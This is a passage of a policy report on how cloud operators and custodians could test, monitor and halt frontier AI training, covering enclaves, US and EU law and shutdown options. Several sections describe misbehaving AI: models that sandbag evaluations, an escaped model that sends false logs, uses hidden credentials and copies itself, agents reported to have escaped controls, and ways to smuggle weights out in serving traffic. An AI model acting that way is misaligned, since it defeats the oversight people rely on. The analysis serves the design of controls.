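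The prototype ran a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from the missing GPU rather than the enclave.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with private data, has since run pilots that come closer to real use. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that ran on an H100 enclave but used an openly available model in place of Anthropic's own. A later pilot used a proprietary, frontier-class model from Google and unpublished test questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and the benchmarking group MLCommons. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,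 frontier-class AI model* describes this later pilot as the first of its kind.

If the hardware works as intended, sealed testing and re-running would divide the information roughly as follows.

| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Machines, hours and power used; which agreed program is running; a pass or fail, if it has to act on one | Weights, training data, test questions |
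| Verifier | Test result; hashes; whether re-run samples match | Weights, training data |
| Developer | Test result; how much information leaves the enclave | Test questions |
| Government | A pass or fail, with a signed report to support it | Weights, training data |

A custodian might want more than a pass or fail result, such as a description of what went wrong. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a way to release extra information with the other side's knowledge. Its sealed AI service must log a signed declaration, visible to the user, before sending a report to the company that provides the service. In a trial, the declared text matched the delivered report exactly. With a similar log, a developer could see everything the custodian received.

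Sealed testing removes one reason to refuse a test, but a developer can still refuse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Flaws in the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of hardware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an earlier flaw that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software. It adds that a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency could produce valid attestations for a fake enclave, and nothing in the design would prevent it.

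In 2025, researchers disclosed two more attacks that extract secrets through physical access to a machine's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current processors encrypt memory. Only new hardware can fix this, and as of 2026 the paper calls waiting for it unrealistic.

Physical attacks are a particular problem when an operator holds the machines, because the enclave is supposed to protect the weights from the operator's staff, who are the people best placed to attach a device to the memory. In colocation, the developer's staff handle the servers instead, so they could tamper with the hardware to forge the reports that the operator relies on.

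Baker and colleagues propose cameras, enclosures that show whether they have been opened, and random inspections to guard against tampering. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from different makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also increases the risk of theft, because a breach of any one enclave could leak the model's weights.

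Harack thinks today's confidential computing is probably good enough to protect commercial models, but not to protect state secrets from a country like the United States or China. It may therefore be too weak for a model dangerous enough to need halting, because a foreign government might try hard to steal it.

### The cost of encryption

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without encryption on one computer with eight Blackwell GPUs. Encryption slowed inference by 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with poorly configured software. It slowed training by 10 to 13 percent, because the GPUs constantly exchange data that they must encrypt. This would add about ten days or more to a 90-day run. At the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX, ten days cost about $410 million.

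*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described a single-GPU limit in April 2026, so eight GPUs are an advance. But a frontier run connects thousands of eight-GPU computers, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the links between them. The overhead of encrypting a whole frontier run is therefore still unclear. A system built only on Nvidia's features wouldn't cover the Google TPUs that Anthropic uses.

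A custodian could avoid most of the cost of enclaves by using them only for tests. Testing takes far fewer machines than training, so the developer could send a checkpoint to an enclave every few weeks while the main run continued without encryption. The main run would have no more protection from the operator's staff than it has today.

### Can danger be written as a rule?

A sealed program can only run checks that somebody has specified beforehand. Baker and colleagues' scheme does not cover how to write good rules, which they call a critical open challenge. It is easy to check that a model scores below Y on a test, but a low score may not mean that the model is safe. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations, and a sealed test would correctly certify those models' low scores.

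Human auditors can follow up an odd result with a new test, but every result they see leaks a little of the developer's information. Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors as an alternative, because the parties could wipe the auditors' memory afterwards. In 2025, the researchers thought it was unclear when AI auditors would be reliable enough.

A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. For example, the developer and the custodian could agree that training must not continue until the latest checkpoint has passed a named set of tests. Hashes and attestations can show whether the tests were run, on which checkpoint, and with what result. People would still have to choose the tests and the passing score, and could choose badly.

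These methods are better suited to checking whether a developer is obeying a halt. Baker and colleagues include halts among the rules their scheme could verify, since further training would create a new model with a suspect history and further deployment would create new outputs from the halted model. An operator could require every enclave that serves a model to attest to the model's hash. The operator would need a list of approved hashes rather than banned ones, because the developer could get around a ban by changing one weight, which would produce a new hash. Somebody would have to test each new version of a model before adding it to the list.

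## May an operator monitor its customers, and may a government make it do so?

An operator's freedom to look inside a customer's work depends first on what it has promised the customer. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) compares the terms of the three largest cloud companies. Amazon promises not to access customers' content without their consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and promises not to build backdoors (hidden ways around its encryption). Google's looser terms let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. All three let customers encrypt their work so that the operator can't read it.

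The same companies keep some right to look for misuse. Amazon's acceptable use policy prohibits promoting violence, terrorism "or other serious harm", and Amazon may investigate suspected violations. Under such terms, an operator could probably investigate a customer if it had good reason to think the customer was building a tool for breaking into networks. But Lu found no public sign that the big operators examine what their customers' models are for.

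A developer and an operator can agree to closer monitoring if they both want it. The legal difficulties begin when a government orders it.

### When does an operator become a government agent?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to search, but it doesn't restrict private companies. If an operator searches a customer's files for its own reasons and reports what it finds, the police can generally look at the same material without a warrant. If the operator searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment applies to its search.

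The Supreme Court has never set a clear test for telling a company's own search from a government search, so the federal appeals courts use several. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to assist the government. Others treat the search as the government's if the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government.

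Most of the cases concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In 2020, one appeals court held that Google, which searched voluntarily, was not a government agent. A year later, another accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for searching.

By the same reasoning, a law that made operators report dangerous training runs they already knew about would probably not turn them into government agents. A law that made them inspect training data probably would, because they don't do this now and could hardly claim to have started for business reasons. An independent custodian would find it harder than a commercial cloud company to argue that it monitors for its own reasons. The cloud company can say that it looks for misuse to protect its reputation, but a custodian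 that a government set up to monitor developers would have no other reason to monitor them.

Automatic monitoring raises a further problem because, without a warrant, the government may not examine more than the company has seen. Two appeals courts ruled against the government when officials opened files that a company's software had flagged but no employee had viewed, though two others allowed it. If an operator's classifier flagged a training run, an employee might therefore need to examine the underlying data before officials could do so without a warrant. Lu points out that the operator would also need its own business reason for that review.

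An operator acting as a government agent may still monitor its customers, but the government needs a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. Warrants suit the investigation of a particular crime better than months of watching a training run that may be legal. Courts allow warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. Congress could try to add frontier AI to the list, but the Supreme Court is reluctant to extend it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels and counted only four such industries.

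### Is a customer's data in the cloud private?

Customers can invoke the Fourth Amendment only where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning that they actually expect privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. A developer that encrypts its weights clearly meets the first condition. Those who think it also meets the second compare encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts accept as grounds for expecting privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a text is more like translating it, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected a letter just because it was in a foreign language. Critics reply that a good encryption key can't be guessed, unlike a foreign language, which anyone can learn.

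The Supreme Court has since moved towards protecting data that companies hold for their customers. In June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed in *Chatrie v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) that police had carried out a search by obtaining Google's location records for phones near a robbed credit union, even though they had asked for only about two hours of data. The majority compared the records to emails and documents that, "even if stored on Google's servers, a user reasonably views as his own". A developer could say the same of its weights and training data. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts will be more likely to protect stored material the more its owner treats it as private property.

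However, the Court relied on how much a person's movements reveal and how hard it is to live without a phone. Neither point helps a company that rents 100,000 accelerators. Justice Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, would ask instead whether the government had searched someone's "papers or effects". A developer might do better under that test, since its weights are easier to describe as property than a phone's location history.

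### Does the protection cover bills and power readings?

Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a business lose Fourth Amendment protection for it. The doctrine comes from two 1970s Supreme Court cases, one about bank records and the other about dialled phone numbers. WilmerHale notes that both are still good law after *Chatrie*, though the doctrine covers less and less of modern technology.

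Lu concludes that the doctrine probably covers records of who bought how much compute and when, because operators keep these for ordinary business. It probably doesn't cover encrypted content. The government therefore wouldn't need a warrant to demand most of the records that reveal a large training run, but it would need one to read the encrypted content.

The legal status of detailed physical measurements is less clear than that of a monthly electricity total, which is an ordinary business record. A current probe on a chip's power cable, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, collects information the customer never knowingly handed over, and sensitive measurements can reveal a model's design. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside with a thermal camera. A developer could argue that a current probe is similar,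 but the decision depended heavily on the special protection of homes.

### Can a contract supply the customer's consent?

A search is lawful if the customer freely consents to it, but courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service is enough. A federal court in California held in 2020 that a Microsoft customer had consented to a scan of his files by accepting the company's terms. An appeals court had held in 2010 that customers still had a right to privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms allowed it to read them. A third court found that a passing reference to law enforcement in the terms was not enough, but that a clear statement that the provider would assist the police counted as consent.

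Lu thinks the big cloud companies' current terms may be too vague to count as consent to monitoring. One reason is that most people never read such terms, but a frontier developer's lawyers read every line of a contract worth billions of dollars. A specific monitoring clause would very likely count as consent, which makes it the simplest legal basis for a custodian's monitoring. But if a law forced every developer to sign the clause, a developer could argue that it had not consented freely.

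### Can a government make an operator report or decrypt?

The First Amendment protects the operator's own right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. Courts generally let the government require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. A report that a customer used 20,000 accelerators for 90 days would easily pass this test. Whether the resulting model could help hackers is a matter of judgement, so Lu expects that courts might examine a duty to report on it more strictly.

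An order to build a backdoor into customers' encryption would face a stronger objection. Lu argues that computer code can be a form of speech, and that an operator's encryption software expresses its public commitment to privacy. Forcing the operator to write a backdoor would make it express the opposite view. Courts would then allow the order only if it served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary. Safety is a compelling purpose, but a backdoor into every customer's data would go much too far when only a few customers might be training dangerous models. Those few could also add their own encryption.

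The argument's weak point is the claim that a backdoor is speech. In the cases that treated encryption code as speech, people wanted to publish the code to share ideas. Many courts distinguish such code from code that performs a task, and a backdoor seems closer to the second kind. Courts had their best chance to settle the question in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a shooter's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never decided the question.

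Lu recommends that governments limit compulsory reports to objective measures of compute use and rely on privacy-preserving technology for anything more. A sealed test that releases only a pass or fail would not need a backdoor. Lu admits that regulators who receive less information can do less with it.

### American know-your-customer rules

American attempts to make operators identify their customers have concentrated on foreigners. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed such a rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The identity checks came from a 2021 executive order, and Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report AI training. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that an operator would have had to report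 a training run if it was aware of a high probability that the model could help with cyberattacks. Deliberately refusing to look would not have excused an operator from reporting. But the proposal didn't require operators to search their customers' work, which is why Lu thinks it would not have made them government agents.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the proposal as never finalised, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

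In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring applicants for some chip-export licences to show that the data center receiving the chips would screen its remote users. The bureau's broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), followed on November 19.

| Measure | What the operator must learn | What it must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal (not in force) | Foreign customers' identity, address and means of payment; any knowledge of a large training run with potential for cyberattacks | Customers from particular countries, if the Commerce Secretary banned them |
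| January 2026 licence conditions | Which remote users are in China, Russia or six other listed places, or have a parent company there | Access for prohibited users; transfer of trained weights to users not named on the licence, unless the bureau agrees |
| November 2026 rule | Who owns or controls a customer, and where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters | Large amounts of compute for companies from China and other listed places, unless the bureau grants a licence |

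Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes the first row's power to ban customers, and Baker McKenzie describes the second row's limit on transferring weights.

The November rule reversed part of the bureau's policy, held since 2009, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Under that policy, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could use them in a Malaysian data center. Now anyone who exports or transfers such chips needs a licence if they know that the data center will supply "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. An operator also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers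 that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An accelerator that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is

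12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 accelerators

At 40 percent utilisation, 750 such accelerators would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small for a frontier run. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer among its own sites. A customer could apparently still avoid it by renting fewer machines from each of several unconnected operators.

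The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. An operator relying on this exemption needs to know what kind of work its customer is doing, and the customer's own account may be its only evidence. Otherwise, the operator needs to know who the customer is and how much compute the customer uses, but not what the customer's model can do.

The November rule is the closest existing precedent for making operators refuse compute to AI developers. But it applies to customers based on nationality, so it doesn't require operators to monitor OpenAI or Anthropic, or give them a reason to stop either company.

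### What does European law ask of operators?

The European Union also puts most of the responsibility on developers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when its model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Act doesn't require the cloud company that supplied the machines to notify the Commission or to identify its customers.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, prevents governments from placing hosting companies under a general duty to monitor what their customers store. A hosting company must tell the authorities if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It might have to report a customer who was using a model to plan an attack, but a risky training run is not necessarily a crime. EU cybersecurity law also requires cloud and data center companies to report serious security incidents affecting their own services, which could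 include a break-in by a customer's model.

Voluntary monitoring is legally easier if the operator does not inspect its customers' data. Training data usually includes personal information, and under the General Data Protection Regulation a cloud company normally handles such information only on its customer's instructions. An operator that searched the data for its own purposes would need a separate legal justification. Machine counts and power readings for a large company are mostly not personal data, so the regulation hardly restricts their use.

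European law could also obstruct an American order. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to try to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in Europe where that access would conflict with EU or national law. An American operator might therefore have trouble handing over weights stored in Ireland, even under a valid US warrant.

### What if the operator also builds models?

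Records that get little constitutional protection can still be valuable to a competitor. Google can see how many of its TPUs Anthropic rents and how heavily Anthropic uses them, and SpaceX can see the same for the machines it rents out at Colossus. Either company could estimate when Anthropic had started a large training run or how quickly demand for Anthropic's models was growing, and time its own releases accordingly.

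Trade-secret law offers some protection. American and European law both cover information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If Google's cloud staff passed Anthropic's confidential plans to Google's model builders, Anthropic could sue. But Anthropic might never find out, and it would struggle to prove that Google had changed a release date because of those plans.

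The same law could discourage a justified warning. US law protects individuals who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to officials, even if they reveal a trade secret. But a model can be dangerous without violating any law, so an engineer at the operator who reported such a model might not be protected.

Competing operators that exchange customer records, as Seferis and Fist suggested, risk breaking antitrust law in America and Europe. A joint decision to cut off one developer could look like an illegal boycott. Operators would face less legal risk if a law specified what they must report.

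If SpaceX, acting alone, stopped an Anthropic training run, its own Grok models would have one less competitor. Anthropic could reasonably suspect sabotage, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the halt was justified if the evidence was confidential. SpaceX could keep its monitoring staff apart from its model builders and let an outside auditor check who had seen Anthropic's records. These measures would reduce the risk of leaks, but SpaceX would still benefit from the halt.

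## How would an operator stop a run, and what would the developer still have?

An operator that decides or is ordered to halt a training run has several options. It can stop only that job if it controls the software on the machines. Disconnecting a cable or switching off a breaker requires only access to the equipment, but also stops other people's work. The times in the table are rough estimates and assume that the operator's staff have prepared beforehand.

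| Action | Time to take effect | What else it disrupts | Cloud operator | Colocation landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the job in the scheduler | Seconds to minutes | Almost nothing | Only if the customer uses the operator's scheduler | No, only the customer can |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to lock people out; a running job may continue for hours | The customer's other work under the same account | Yes | No, only the customer can |
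| Isolate the network | Seconds | Every service that uses the same links | Yes, inside the cluster and to the outside | Only the link to the outside |
| Stop the servers | Minutes | Other jobs on the same servers | Yes, remotely | Only by cutting power to the customer's racks |
| Cut the building's power | Seconds, once backup power is off too | Everything in the building, and possibly the local grid | Yes, if it runs the building | Yes |

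### From a pause to a power cut

Engineers have already tested pausing AI jobs to reduce electricity use when demand on the grid peaks. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on 256 Nvidia A100s in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. The software paused some jobs, took accelerators away from others and capped the chips' power. After a 15-minute ramp down, it cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours. Training jobs could save a checkpoint immediately before they stopped, and all 33 experiments met their targets.

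However, the trial depended on the customer's cooperation. Each job carried a tag for how much slowdown its user would accept, and the training code included a routine for saving and stopping on request. A developer that opposed a halt could remove the routine or tag its run as tolerating no slowdown, since the software left such runs alone. Frontier developers also often run their own schedulers on rented machines, so a cloud operator may be unable to pause a job unless the contract gives it a way to do so. Where the operator controls the chips' settings, a power cap would slow a run without ending it. This would suit the milder response that Heim and colleagues had in mind, in which a customer gets less compute during an investigation.

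Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let people and programs use the machines. Revoking them prevents the developer from starting new jobs, but a job already running may not need them again until it tries to save its next checkpoint, so the operator also has to end the running sessions. Revocation also locks out the engineers who could have shut the run down in an orderly way. A colocation landlord doesn't issue these credentials and can revoke only the badges that open the doors.

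If the operator cuts a site's outside network connection, the site can't serve a model to the public or send the weights elsewhere, but a training run continues because its data is already there. If the operator instead cuts the fast links between servers, training stops within about a second, when the accelerators next try to exchange their corrections.

A cloud operator could also slow only some of those links, dividing a cluster into small groups of chips with fast links inside each group and slow ones between them. Existing models would keep serving users, but a large training run would become impractical, because such runs link thousands of chips, while efficient inference needs only dozens to the low hundreds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The paper estimates that data centers could have these limits on links between groups within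 one or two years, though better methods of distributed training might defeat them.

A cloud operator can stop a run by switching off its servers through the small management computer built into each one, which works even when the server's main software doesn't respond. The run loses any progress since its last checkpoint. The operator can leave other servers on, and inspectors could use cameras to confirm that the right ones had stopped. A colocation landlord usually has no access to the management computers and would have to cut power at the breakers that feed the customer's racks.

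Cutting power to a whole building is the crudest option. It stops any hospital records or payment systems that share the site, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centers. It can also affect nearby hospitals and homes, because rapid swings in a cluster's power draw can disturb them as well as other computers on the site, as *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains.

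In July 2026, a power line failed near Washington, D.C., and data centers in Northern Virginia switched to their backup supplies. About 3.1 gigawatts of demand left the grid in roughly 30 seconds, according to *A downed power line revealed a growing AI data center problem* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian report based partly on TechCrunch and Reuters. The power surplus peaked at 3.49 gigawatts and took another 11 minutes to settle. Lights flickered across the region, but there was no blackout.

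That is about the demand of ten sites with 100,000 of Nvidia's newest accelerators each. The grid could probably cope with suddenly losing one site, but a government that wanted to stop all ten at once should warn the grid operator and spread the shutdown over several minutes. Owens (2026) argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that policy should cover how data centers behave on the grid as well as what they cost. Rules for disconnecting gradually would also make a large halt safer.

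### Six ways to stop a rogue model, and why each may fail

The Virginia data centers vanished from the grid because they had switched to their own power, so a utility that disconnects a data center may not stop its computers. This is a central finding of Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. They asked whether American authorities could use electricity to stop a model that had escaped human control, and arranged the possible responses as a ladder:

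| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The model hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The model has accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
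| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, a single missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the model uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

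Most of the first three rungs depend on the developer. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why these rungs might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to act, the model has turned the developer's systems against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. An independent operator would be most useful when the developer is unwilling. It could also help with disagreement if someone had already agreed what it should do when the evidence was unclear.

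The four failures could happen together, because a capable model might deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise stop it. In the paper's main example, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data center. The model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the company false logs. The landlord's power meter would be much harder to falsify, but it would show only that the servers were busy. Separating the developer from the operator makes deception harder but not impossible, because a model that can deceive one company's staff might also deceive the other's.

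Rung four is the last one that the data center's own staff can carry out alone. If they refuse, the authorities must rely on outsiders such as internet carriers and utilities. Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop", partly because on-site power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. They also conclude that officials currently have no lawful way to cut the power fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that a model might use the delay to copy itself elsewhere.

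On-site power is becoming more common. Vincent (2026) writes in *Power First* that data center companies are turning their emergency generators into permanent sources of supply. In October 2026, an American emergency order let a power distributor direct large customers onto their backup supplies to prevent blackouts, as Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*. Such customers plan for losing the grid, and their computers are supposed to keep working when it happens.

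But some of the largest AI sites have no backup power. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips skipped backup* (Rojas, 2026) describes a site that has neither generators nor batteries because its grid connection works about 99.99 percent of the time, which means less than an hour of interruption a year. A utility could stop this site by opening one connection. Training can tolerate such interruptions because it resumes from checkpoints, so other training sites may also decide that generators aren't worth the money.

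Elsewhere, whoever runs the building has a clear advantage over the utility, because they control the generators and batteries as well as the main supply. In a cloud data center on leased land or in a leased building, the landlord may run the building rather than the cloud company.

### Who controls each switch?

Later steps on the ladder aren't always more disruptive than earlier ones. Switching off one server can do less damage than revoking the account of a customer with thousands of servers. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the kind of switch and the size of its effect as separate questions. It divides interventions into levels, from chips and buildings to software and communications, and each level includes both narrow and broad actions. On the network, for example,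 an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. At the physical level, it can disconnect one chip or an entire data center.

Each level also has "intervention owners", the parties with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown. They don't have to be the model's owner or developer. Someone who orders a halt has to know where the incident is coming from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who can take that action, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

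These questions are fairly easy to answer for a large training run, since the operator knows which building it is in and can watch the power draw fall. They are much harder for a model already in use. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an account or an address might stop someone misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed might require several broad actions at once.

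Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) also observes that powerful AI systems run on many computers, with no single plug to pull. It reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Automatic procedures can act much faster than a phone call to a data center. But the developer can change or disable them, so they don't help if the developer refuses to stop.

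### How much work does a halt destroy?

Checkpoints make even an abrupt halt cheap in lost work. Suppose 100,000 accelerators are training a model and save a checkpoint every hour. If the operator cuts the power just before a save, the run loses

100,000 accelerators × 1 hour = 100,000 accelerator-hours

A halt at a random moment loses half that on average. A 90-day run uses 216 million accelerator-hours, so the worst case loses less than 0.05 percent of the work. An orderly pause, with a checkpoint saved just before it, loses almost none.

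Idle time costs far more. If the machines stand still for a day, the waste is

100,000 accelerators × 24 hours = 2.4 million accelerator-hours

or 24 times the worst-case loss from the sudden stop. The length of a halt therefore matters much more than how gently it begins. An operator that stops a run on a false alarm and restarts it after an hour wastes at most about 200,000 accelerator-hours, plus the time the engineers need to reload the checkpoint and replace any machines that fail to come back. This is an argument for stopping first and investigating afterwards, as long as the investigation is quick.

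The waste from a longer halt also depends on what the machines do in the meantime. If the halt covers only one run, the developer can use the accelerators for experiments or to serve its existing models, and much of the 2.4 million hours would still be useful. Cutting power to the building leaves all the machines idle, and who pays for that idle time affects how willing an operator would be to act.

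An abrupt halt does little to set a developer back, because it deletes at most an hour of work and the developer still has the rest.

### Stopping a run and stopping a model in use

A site large enough for a frontier training run is hard to hide, and the developer can't easily move the run to a few spare servers. Serving the finished model takes far less hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the weights, and four ordinary eight-GPU servers would leave some memory for the computation. Serving millions of users takes many such groups of servers, but the groups can be in different places. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a dangerous model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to train it.

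To stop a deployed model completely, someone has to find every copy. Barnett and colleagues list this search among their emergency measures and suggest, for example, tracing a model through its internet address. The search may be impossible if the copies have spread to hijacked personal computers. Stricter identity checks at cloud companies and online banks could slow the spread by making it harder for a model to rent machines or open accounts. But Vermeer told Hall he thought local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen by September 2026.

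It is therefore much easier to stop a model during training, while it exists in one or two places, than after its release. But the operator also has the least evidence during training that the model is dangerous.

### What the developer still has

After a halt, the developer still has its staff, its training code, its data and whatever compute it rents elsewhere. It usually also has a recent checkpoint, and anyone who has the checkpoint can continue the run.

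Suppose an operator halts the 90-day run on day 60. The remaining work is

30 days × 100,000 accelerators = 3 million accelerator-days

If the developer can free 50,000 similar accelerators at another operator, it needs 60 more days to finish. Not counting the time to set up the new site, the model is ready on day 120, which is 30 days late. If the new site uses a different kind of chip, such as Google's TPUs in place of Nvidia's GPUs, the engineers also have to adapt their software, but they don't have to start training over. The developer might not finish the run at all, since a checkpoint from two-thirds of the way through already contains a working model that it could test, improve or put into service.

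Even a month's delay gives outside experts time to test the model and a government time to decide whether to act. But a developer that expects a halt can shorten the delay by reserving machines in advance.

A developer can quickly move a checkpoint to another site. The checkpoint contains the weights and the records that the training software needs to resume. With a common training method, it takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a trillion weights. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would transfer all of it in about 19 minutes, and the weights alone in under three. If the operator announces a halt an hour in advance, the developer has ample time to make a copy.

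The operator can avoid this by cutting the outside connection before stopping the servers. But a careful developer probably already sends checkpoints routinely to another site, to guard against fires and equipment failures. In that case a surprise halt doesn't help, because a copy is already at the other site.

### Binding every operator or holding the checkpoints

One way to address the restart problem is to make the halt binding on every operator, so that the developer still has its checkpoint but nowhere to run it. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to build the capacity for such a coordinated halt. This approach is most promising for training because fewer than ten operators can host a frontier run, as Seferis and Fist noted.

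The authorities would have to know where the AI chips were. Barnett and colleagues think the technology for tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers is ready, but that chips that securely report their own location are far from ready. Concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centers would take significant effort.

Each operator would also have to recognise the run it was supposed to refuse. It could refuse all large jobs from the developer, which is simple but blocks harmless work. The developer might then rent machines through another company, so the operators would need to know who each large order was for. Developers that own their sites would have to obey as well. Google, for example, couldn't be relied on to enforce a halt it was resisting. A limit on large jobs also wouldn't prevent a developer from serving a finished model on four servers, or from taking its checkpoint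 to a country outside the agreement.

The other reply is to give a custodian control of the checkpoints as well as the machines. The training cluster would save every checkpoint to storage the custodian controlled, encrypted with a key the developer didn't have. The developer's engineers could work on the model inside the site, but they couldn't take away a usable copy. If the operator halted the run in the example on day 60, the developer would have to start again. The full run would take 180 days on 50,000 accelerators, so the model would be ready on day 240 instead of day 120.

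The custodian would have to watch the outside connection closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions limiting how much information can leave a data center. Such a limit could work because weights are much larger than the messages and test results engineers need to send. If only 10 gigabytes a day could leave, two terabytes of weights would take 200 days. Compressing the weights would shorten this to perhaps 50 days, but the custodian would still have time to notice the transfer.

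The limit works less well where the site also serves the public. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 400 gigabytes of text daily. Someone who could hide the weights in that traffic could get them out in only five days. Training and serving the public would therefore have to happen at separate sites, and each site that served the model would need its own custodian. This would be a large change for a company like Anthropic, whose models run in the data centers of several competing cloud providers.

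Custody also creates new risks. Anyone who broke into the custodian's storage could steal the model, and a lost key could destroy months of work. A second copy with another custodian would protect against loss but give thieves another target. Barnett and colleagues list one technology that would make theft less serious, models that run only on particular hardware, but they rate its readiness as low, a grade they give to ideas without a working prototype. The developer also keeps its data and methods, so it can train the model again, and more cheaply each year as algorithms improve.

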